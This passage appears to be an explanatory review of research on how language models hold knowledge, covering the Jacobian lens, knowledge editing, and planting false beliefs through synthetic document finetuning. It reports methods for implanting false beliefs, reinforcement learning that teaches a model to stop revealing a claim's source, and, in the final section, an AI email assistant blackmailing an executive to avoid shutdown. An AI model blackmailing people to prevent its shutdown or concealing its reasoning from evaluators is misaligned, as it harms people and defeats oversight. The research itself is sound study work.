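Their second measure, *knowledge topology stability*, captures whether the activations for different facts keep their relative distances from one condition to another. For example, if the activations for Teresa Obrecht's observatory are closer to those for one other director's observatory than to those for a third director's in the original wording, they should also be closer when the questions are in French. The measure is the correlation between the rankings of all these distances under two conditions.

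Both measures were linked to later accuracy. The researchers retested Qwen2.5-7B on questions it had answered correctly in the original wording, using a kind of change they had left out when calculating stability. It answered 83.8% correctly for facts with higher latent state stability and 66.3% for those with lower stability. For the second measure, the figures were 90.1% and 65.8%.

Well-known facts are probably both easier and more stable, so the link between stability and correctness does not show that stability produces correct answers. When Shi and colleagues accounted for the model, the type of fact and the type of change, adding drift raised the AUC for predicting changed answers by only 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

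Latent state stability did not rise steadily with model size. Between the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 81.1% while stability fell from 0.545 to 0.480. A model can also have stable activations without knowing the answer. Gemma-3-1B solved only 2.2% of the mathematical problems, but its stability on them was 0.684, higher than the 0.565 for Qwen2.5-32B, which solved 75.6%. Comparisons between models also depend on the method, since using the raw activations gave a ranking that correlated only 0.47 with the main one.

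To test whether the activations affect the answer, Shi and colleagues copied them from the original question into a reworded one. Copying them in the last quarter of the layers recovered the right answer in 87% of cases, compared with 7% when the activations were for a different fact of the same kind. However, the model may have already computed its answer by those layers, in which case the researchers were mostly copying the answer itself.

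### Reading activations as words

A researcher using a probe has to decide in advance what to look for. The *Jacobian lens* avoids this by turning activations into a list of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, introduced the lens to find concepts that a model is ready to mention, whether or not it does.

The method starts from the effect of a very small change to one layer's activations. Such a change alters the activations in the final layer, and with them the probability of each word that the model might write, either immediately or later. A table of numbers called the *Jacobian* records how much each final activation changes for a given change in each earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gave them one table, *J*, for each layer. To read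 the activations *h*, they calculated:

word probabilities = softmax(*W* × norm(*Jh*))

*W* is the model's table for turning final activations into word scores, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" converts the scores into probabilities. A pattern of activations may lead to a word in one text for reasons specific to that text. Averaging keeps the patterns that generally make the model more likely to produce the word.

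For example, when Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. The researchers use the term *J-space* for the set of states that can be formed by combining a few such word patterns. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

They then tested whether the model uses these patterns by removing the pattern for one word and adding the pattern for another. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

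| Ability | Task | Swap | Change in the answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Think of a sport, then name it | Soccer to rugby | Soccer to rugby | 88%, counting any word that reached the top five |
| Silent reasoning | Give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs | Spider to ant | 8 to 6 | 70% of 50 questions |
| Flexible reuse | Give the capital, language or continent of France | France to China | Paris to Beijing, French to Chinese, Europe to Asia | 40% of 192 trials, or 53% with a swap of double strength |

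The first result is the least surprising, because the researchers chose the patterns for their effect on what the model says. To check that these patterns matter more than others, they built a representation of each concept by another method and split it into parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part made up 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new word among the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part. Injecting lens patterns also changed what the model reported in a test like Lindsey's concept injection.

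The silent reasoning test is more informative, because the word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. "Spider" is the bridge entity between the two steps, and swapping its pattern for another changed the result of the second step. This swap took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, so the model seems to have used the bridge entity before it had the answer. That makes it less likely that the swap worked only because the pattern for "spider" already contained some of the pattern for "8".

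The France test comes close to what Davies's account of tacit knowledge requires. A single internal change altered the answers to several different questions, which is good evidence that those answers had a common cause. The overall success rate was modest because it varied widely by subject. Swaps between countries worked best and swaps between small numbers worked poorly. Most failures occurred when the original concept was already weak in the lens. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may not capture how it represents them. The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

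#### What remains without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest word patterns at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, and its scores hardly changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions, on judging whether a text was positive or negative, or on finding answers in a passage. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero with the heaviest removal. Its translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets also fell well below the level of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 with its J-space intact.

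Performance on school mathematics problems dropped much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered immediately, as the earlier comparisons of written and latent reasoning would suggest.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not involve the J-space. That seems too broad, because although the model could still choose the right fact from a list, it did much worse on TriviaQA, where it had to produce the answer itself.

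#### A workspace like the brain's?

The title of the paper by Gurnee and colleagues refers to the *global workspace theory* of consciousness. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work separately and unconsciously, and people become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that all these systems can use. Anthropic invited comments from Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. In their reply, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they call the discovery of the J-space a landmark.

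They accept that the model can report the contents of the J-space and use them in many kinds of reasoning, that the J-space holds only a small selection of what the model represents, and that many parts of the network read from it and write to it. They also accept that flexible reasoning needs the J-space and routine processing does not. They see early signs that the model monitors itself, such as the word "damn" appearing in the J-space after it fails to suppress a thought.

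Their doubts concern how similar the J-space is to the workspace in the brain:

- *Entry.* In people, a stimulus enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all. The first draft of the paper did not show this. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model mixtures of two country names and found that its middle layers usually settled on one of them, but Dehaene and Naccache still want a fuller demonstration.
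- *Capacity.* About 25 word patterns can be active at once, compared with three or four items in human working memory. Many of the words overlap in meaning, and a later analysis put the number of separate ideas at around six.
- *Continuing activity.* Loops between brain regions keep information in the human workspace. A language model passes its activations through the layers once for each token, although the sequence of layers and the text it writes may partly take the place of loops.

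They add that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events, so it probably has a very different sense of self. Anthropic says that none of the experiments shows whether Claude feels anything. The experiments can still test knowledge, because the swaps measure what changes a model's answers.

### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe or a lens finds information in a model, but only an intervention can test whether the model uses it, as Herrmann and Levinstein's standard requires. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, gave Claude passages in various languages without naming the language, then set several tasks for each. When a passage was in Spanish, they replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

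| Task | Original answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether a version with a French sentence in it switches language | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so the lens alone gave no reason to think that the model used the pattern in the first two tasks but not in the last two.

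A model can also use information that the lens does not show. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke each line at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping the patterns that represent numbers in the forties with those that represent numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

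The role of a pattern can depend on the layer. In an experiment that Dehaene and Naccache describe, a passage hinted at France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. In one task the model had to name the country, and in the other it had to name a different one. Removing the pattern for "France" from early layers of the workspace hardly affected the model's ability to name France in the first task, but made it wrongly say "France" about five times as often in the second. Removing the pattern from later layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks.

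An intervention that leaves the answer unchanged is harder to interpret than one that changes it. Claude kept writing in Spanish after the swap to French, so it must still have been using information about the passage's language. The swap shows only that Claude did not get this information from the pattern the researchers had changed.

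## Planting a false claim and measuring how far it spreads

Researchers can change what a model has learned by planting a claim, then check where else the claim turns up. Swapping an internal pattern, by contrast, affects the model only while the swap lasts. Researchers use false claims because the model is unlikely to have learned them anywhere else. If a model gives 350°F as the temperature for baking a cake before the planting and 450°F afterwards, the planting caused the change. Researchers must compare the results with the original model's because a model can rate some false claims as plausible without ever having been trained on them.

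### Edits that did not spread

Early tests planted single facts by editing a model's weights, as Meng and colleagues did when they moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, gave the name *ripple effects* to the other changes that such an edit requires. In one example, they gave the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, and checked six things:

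| Check | Question after the edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Step after the edit | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Step before the edit | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe |
| Other names | Who is a sibling of Prince Rogers Nelson? | Carminowe |
| Preservation | Who is another sibling of Prince? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
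| Specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

The researchers counted only edits the model could repeat and questions whose original answers it had known. Even so, accuracy across the six checks averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and editing method. The edits carried over well to other names, with at least 86.8% accuracy, but poorly to consequences. With Meng's editing method on GPT-2, accuracy was 26.5% on the logic questions and about 38% on both kinds of two-step question.

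Part of this was due to damage from the edit rather than the new fact failing to spread. The edited GPT-2 answered only 37.6% of the specificity questions correctly, although the edit should not have changed those answers. In a sample of wrong answers from three models, at most a third were the model's old answer. Most were unrelated answers or statements that the model didn't know. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked much better, scoring 29 points higher than Meng's method for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

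*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains of facts. In one case, the edits made James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and moved the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing. The model then had to name the city where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator is headquartered. After editing with the method that gave the best recall, GPT-J repeated 96.2% of the edited facts but correctly answered only 7.0% of the questions about their consequences. It had answered 40.5% of the same questions correctly before the edits.

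The drop may overstate the failure, because GPT-J could have answered some of the original questions through shortcuts. Many texts connect *WALL-E* with Pixar, but none connects it with Beijing. Still, a chain of thought raised the score after editing only to 11.8%, whereas Balesni's models could usually combine invented facts learned through fine-tuning when they wrote out their reasoning. GPT-J is a weaker model, but the edits may also have changed its answer to one kind of sentence without making the new fact available in other contexts. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) distinguishes between such explanations by scoring the edited fact, the unedited fact and the combined question separately, with the edited fact first in some questions and second in others.

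### Three ways to plant a claim

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted whole stories instead of single sentences. They chose 24 false claims at four levels of plausibility and planted them one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Level | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | 5 | In December 2024, the Assad regime quickly crushed an uprising. |
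| Event before the training data end | 5 | In August 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution. |
| Subtle technical error | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
| Egregious error | 9 | Professional bakers recommend 450°F for cakes. |

For each claim, they used a description several paragraphs long of a world in which it is true, with supporting evidence and some of its implications. The bakers in the cake story also use frozen butter and add vinegar and olive oil to the batter. The researchers compared three ways of planting these stories:

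- *Prompting.* Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation), and the researchers used the most effective one.
- *Direct weight edits.* They broke the story into single-sentence facts and wrote these into the weights with a recent editing method, AlphaEdit.
- *Synthetic document finetuning* (SDF). A language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

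The documents for one claim totaled about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate. Slocum and colleagues then measured belief depth with tests of generality, robustness and internal representation.

### From a recipe to a maintenance budget

The generality tests ask for something that the claim should affect without mentioning the claim. For the cake story, they can be set beside a direct question:

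| Test | Task | How the claim could show |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | At what temperature should I bake a cake? | 450°F |
| Practical task | Write a program for a smart oven. | The cake setting is 450°F |
| Consequence | What heat safety rules does a commercial bakery need? | Rules suited to hotter ovens |
| Estimate | How much do bakeries spend on maintaining equipment? | Hotter ovens wear out sooner |

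The last task requires the model to consider how long an oven lasts, connect that with its operating temperature, and turn the result into a budget.

Prompting and SDF both led models to use the planted claims in all three kinds of indirect task, while direct weight edits mostly failed. Models were less likely to use the egregious claims, which include the cake story, in the practical tasks. But some egregious claims still affected answers on distant topics. For example, planting a false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

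The scores for different tasks are not directly comparable because the tasks had different rules for unclear responses. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified each response as fitting the false story, fitting the truth, or ambiguous, and the researchers left out the ambiguous ones. In practical tasks, the judge had to label unclear responses ambiguous, so a smart-oven program without a cake setting would be left out. In the consequence test, a response that didn't mention the planted story normally counted as agreement with the truth.

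Success on these tasks also doesn't prove that the model derived anything, because some of the 40,000 documents about hot ovens may already discuss bakery safety or worn-out equipment. The most informative experiment kept the number of documents fixed and varied how different they were. Models trained only on paraphrases of the story gave the planted answer to direct questions about as often as models trained on varied documents, but they used the claim much less in the indirect tasks. Slocum and colleagues conclude that varied documents force a model to connect the claim with its other knowledge. But varied documents may also just state more of the consequences covered by the tests. Removing every mention of oven wear from the documents before asking the model for the maintenance budget would help distinguish these explanations.

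A model can also seem to use a claim because it brings the claim up everywhere. One model trained on a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when asked about careers in health policy. Such a model could do well on generality tests by mentioning the claim whether or not it is relevant. Adding web pages to the training text reduced the problem, as did starting each synthetic document with a marker, which taught the model to raise the topic mainly after that marker. The final models still mentioned their planted topics somewhat more often than the original model did.

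### Holding on to a claim under challenge

Kansas voters rejected the abortion amendment in 2022. To test robustness, the researchers told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. The SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model answered that voters had defeated it. The prompted model evidently could have given the correct result all along and had been following its instructions. Across the 24 claims, prompted models stopped asserting the false claims when challenged this way, while SDF models kept asserting all but some of the egregious ones.

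In another test, Claude argued against the claim over four turns, and the SDF models usually stuck to it. Claude's arguments could be mild, however. In the published debate about Kansas, Claude questioned whether such a narrow result could change the law so quickly, but never said that voters had rejected the amendment.

Direct evidence had much more effect. The SDF models often abandoned the planted claim when a simulated web search returned an accurate account. The original model also often abandoned the truth when the search returned the false account, and the two effects were similar in size for most kinds of claim. The original model's firmness is a better standard for judging a planted belief than perfect firmness, because Dutta and colleagues found that models also give up correct answers under pressure.

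More reasoning made little difference. The researchers planted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it think critically for up to 1,200 tokens. It changed its position partway through at most 10% of the time. One response mentioned that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F. Slocum and colleagues point out that current training may not teach models to question firm beliefs, so later models could behave differently.

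Ordinary SDF seems to teach a model something other than pretending that a claim is true. To test this, the researchers trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt called the story false and told the model to pretend that it was true. The model stopped asserting the claim once they removed that prompt. But when they put a warning at the top of every SDF document that its contents were false, the model still learned all but the egregious claims, even though it could recognise the warnings when asked about them.

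#### The inverse-cube law

Another of the egregious claims was that Isaac Newton discovered an inverse-cube law of gravity and published it in his *Principia* in 1687. Under this law, doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to an eighth, rather than to a quarter as in the real inverse-square law. The planted law conflicts with much of the rest of physics, and the story must specify details such as whether the Earth's year still has the same length.

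After SDF, the model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong with the text, it correctly identified the law as false.

The model may have kept both laws and retrieved one or the other depending on the form of the question. Solving a physics problem requires a formula, and the fine-tuning had supplied a new one. A request for criticism may lead the model to compare that formula with everything else it has learned about gravity.

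The request also hinted that the text contained an error, because it said that a model with false beliefs had written the text. A reader given that hint will suspect the statement that fits worst with the rest of physics. In these tests, models rejected planted claims more often when told that another model had written the text than when told that they had written it themselves. An experimenter could measure the effect of such hints by putting the true inverse-square law in a text, asking the same question, and counting how often the model wrongly objects to the law.

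The hint did not get the SDF model to correct the false claim in the Kansas case. When asked what was false in an account that said the amendment had passed, the model gave a muddled objection about a six-week abortion ban and then repeated that the amendment had passed.

### Standard and adversarial probes

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether models represent planted claims the same way they represent true ones. They trained a standard truth probe on general knowledge, then applied it to pairs of statements, one from the false story and one stating the truth. They counted a claim as successfully planted if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true statement as false. Prompting and SDF both usually met this test, except with the most egregious claims.

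This test is easy to pass, since prompting was enough. The probe marked prompted models' claims as true, even though the models abandoned those claims as soon as someone asked them to think again. The probe may have detected which answer the current context supported, rather than an answer the model would keep in another context.

In a second, stricter test, the researchers used the same methods to plant 20 false claims and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics on which they had planted nothing. They trained an *adversarial probe* on 59 of the 60 topics to separate the planted falsehoods from everything else, then tested it on the remaining topic, repeating this for each topic. The probe detected most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed all five SDF claims about events after the end of the training data and three of the five about earlier events.

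The researchers warn that a probe can distinguish a planted false claim from true ones even if the model does not disbelieve it. The planted true claims should stop the probe from merely detecting synthetic documents, but the documents about false claims may differ in other ways. An analysis of one such probe found that it responded partly to signs of hypothetical scenarios and partly to whether something was normal or expected. The synthetic documents also contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages. The probe could therefore have learned to detect claims that the documents presented as surprising, which might include true ones.

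The probe's failure to detect a planted claim also doesn't prove that the model believes it. A probe trained on 59 topics might miss a difference that it could find with more data. And the claims it missed most consistently were about events too recent to be in the model's training data, so the model had learned nothing that contradicted them.

### A single model for any claim

SDF requires a new round of training for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would believe any claim placed in a special field of its system prompt (*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*). They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, putting each document's claim in the field before the document. Then they put new claims in the field and used the model normally. They call this *prompt-conditioned SDF*.

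Their main score, the *belief rate*, is the share of responses that act on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source, even in the chain of thought. A response containing "according to the provided facts" doesn't count. They report that, on simple questions about unseen claims, the rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. An appendix that leaves out responses citing the prompt gives lower rates for the same models, about 0.54 after 100 claims and 0.76 after 4,000. The main rates may therefore include some of those responses.

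The same generator wrote the training claims and the unseen ones, which probably made the test easier. On claims from two public datasets, one of them Cohen's collection of edits, the rate rose from about 16% after 100 training claims to about 60% after 4,000. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the unseen claims, but the rate of doing so without citing the prompt was at most 20%. Its behavior was mostly closer to following an instruction than to using its own knowledge.

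After push-back, the prompt-conditioned model also asserted the planted claims less often than models trained by ordinary SDF on the specific claim. In this test, a user asks about a claim, says that reliable sources contradict it, and then insists on a correction. The prompt-conditioned model still asserted the false claim at the end of 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

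#### The falsity reading

Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, which turns activations into words, to look for signs that the model internally represented a claim as false. At each middle layer, they counted how many of the lens's top ten words were terms such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". The table gives the average count just after the model processed the claim.

| Model | False claim | True claim |
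|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| SDF on this claim | 0.006 | – |
| SDF on a different claim | 0.324 | – |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.013 | 0.010 |

The prompt-conditioned model therefore showed no more sign of falsity for a false claim than for a true one. But training had also lowered the count for false statements placed in the system prompt outside the special field, from 1.74 in the original model to about 0.3 in the trained ones. A low count may partly mean that the model has become less likely to register falsity in its prompt generally.

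In the prompt-conditioned model, a claim's falsity reading did not predict how often the model defended the claim (the correlation was 0.03). If the reading measured belief, it should also have predicted this.

### Why training on the test spoils it

The prompt-conditioned model still cited its prompt too often, so Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning. They rewarded the model only if it acted on the claim and never named the prompt as the source in its answer or reasoning. Its belief rate on the claims from public datasets rose from about 0.55 to at least 0.74.

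This rise is hard to interpret, because the model could earn the reward either by coming to believe the claim or by no longer mentioning where it came from. Before this training, silence about the source was a useful sign, because a model that was following an instruction would often say so. Afterwards, a model that is only playing along has learned to keep silent too. A ratio expresses the loss:

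strength of a pass as evidence = P(pass if it believes) ÷ P(pass if it plays along)

If models that believe the claim pass a test 90% of the time and models that only pretend to believe it pass 10% of the time, a pass favours belief over pretence by 9 to 1. If training raises those rates to 95% and 80%, a pass favours belief by only about 1.2 to 1.

Even a perfect belief rate can fail to measure what it should. In one failed training run, the model reached a rate of 1.0 by writing almost no reasoning, which left it little room to mention the prompt.

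Tests that played no part in the reward are better evidence. After the extra training, the model held on to 55% of claims under push-back, up from 47%, but it did slightly worse on questions that took the truth for granted. These changes are much smaller than the gain in the rewarded score. The correlation between the falsity reading and holding on to a claim, however, became −0.37, which counts in favour of the lens because the model now defended claims less often when the lens showed more signs of falsity.

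Choosing a method by its test scores creates a milder version of the same problem. Slocum and colleagues used belief tests to improve all three planting methods, and used one of those tests to select the system prompts. They developed SDF on Llama 3 70B, and that model then scored highest among the open models they tried. They say they can't tell whether claims are easier to plant in that model or they had tuned the method to it.

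### Are planted claims like ordinary knowledge?

Planted claims can stand in for ordinary knowledge only if models treat the two alike. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers have to check for a planted belief in much the same way as for any other. It also suggests that whether a belief changes with context probably depends more on its content than on how the model acquired it. Slocum and colleagues' results support the point about content, since the probability that the original model gave to a false claim predicted about 60% of the variation in how well SDF planted it. The gravity case may therefore reflect a conflict with most of what the model knows rather than a general weakness of planted knowledge.

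The amount of text is a larger difference. Implanting one claim in a model typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, all written to agree with one another. Few ordinary facts have that much consistent text behind them. An obscure date may appear in a handful of texts, and a disputed theory appears beside its rivals. SDF claims are probably a better model of famous, heavily repeated facts than of the rest of a model's knowledge.

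When a claim is implausible, repeating a small set of documents also works less well than training on many different ones. One egregious claim was that programmers widely use a comment to tell reviewers to ignore the code below it. The model gave the planted answer to 80% of direct questions after training once on 40,000 documents, but to only 50% after training 20 times on 2,000 documents.

This may help explain why planted stories spread further than the pairs of invented facts that models could not combine without written reasoning. Those models were trained only on rewordings of each fact, not on documents about its consequences. The models in the generality tests also wrote full responses, so they could state the planted claim before using it.

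#### Side effects on the sense of what is real

Thousands of confident documents about things that don't exist may also make a model more credulous. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by asking whether various people, places and things were real or fictional, and recording the probability that the model gave to "real". The fictional ones included famous fictions such as Hogwarts and names that the researchers had just made up, such as the mineral orrenite. *Reality separation* is the average probability for real things minus the average for fictional ones, so 1 means a perfect distinction. These are the results for the made-up names:

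| Model | Real things | Made-up things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| SDF on one claim | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The models became more willing to accept things they had never heard of, especially after SDF on a single claim, but they did not come to doubt real things. For famous fictions, the separation stayed above 0.92 in all three. Sutradhar and Roger do not mention mixing ordinary web pages into the single-claim training. Slocum and colleagues did mix them in, and their version of SDF might do less harm.

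A more credulous model could seem to hold a planted claim deeply because it accepts more of what it reads. Training can also change behaviour unrelated to the claim. In one scenario, an AI email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and has the opportunity to blackmail him. The original Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed him in 121 of 240 attempts, compared with 33 of 240 for the version trained with prompt-conditioned SDF and reinforcement learning. Stating in the special field that the situation was real made no clear difference. The trained model blackmailed him in 8 of 120 attempts with that statement and in 13 of 120 with the field empty. To attribute a change in behaviour to a planted claim, an experimenter therefore needs a second model trained the same way on a different claim.
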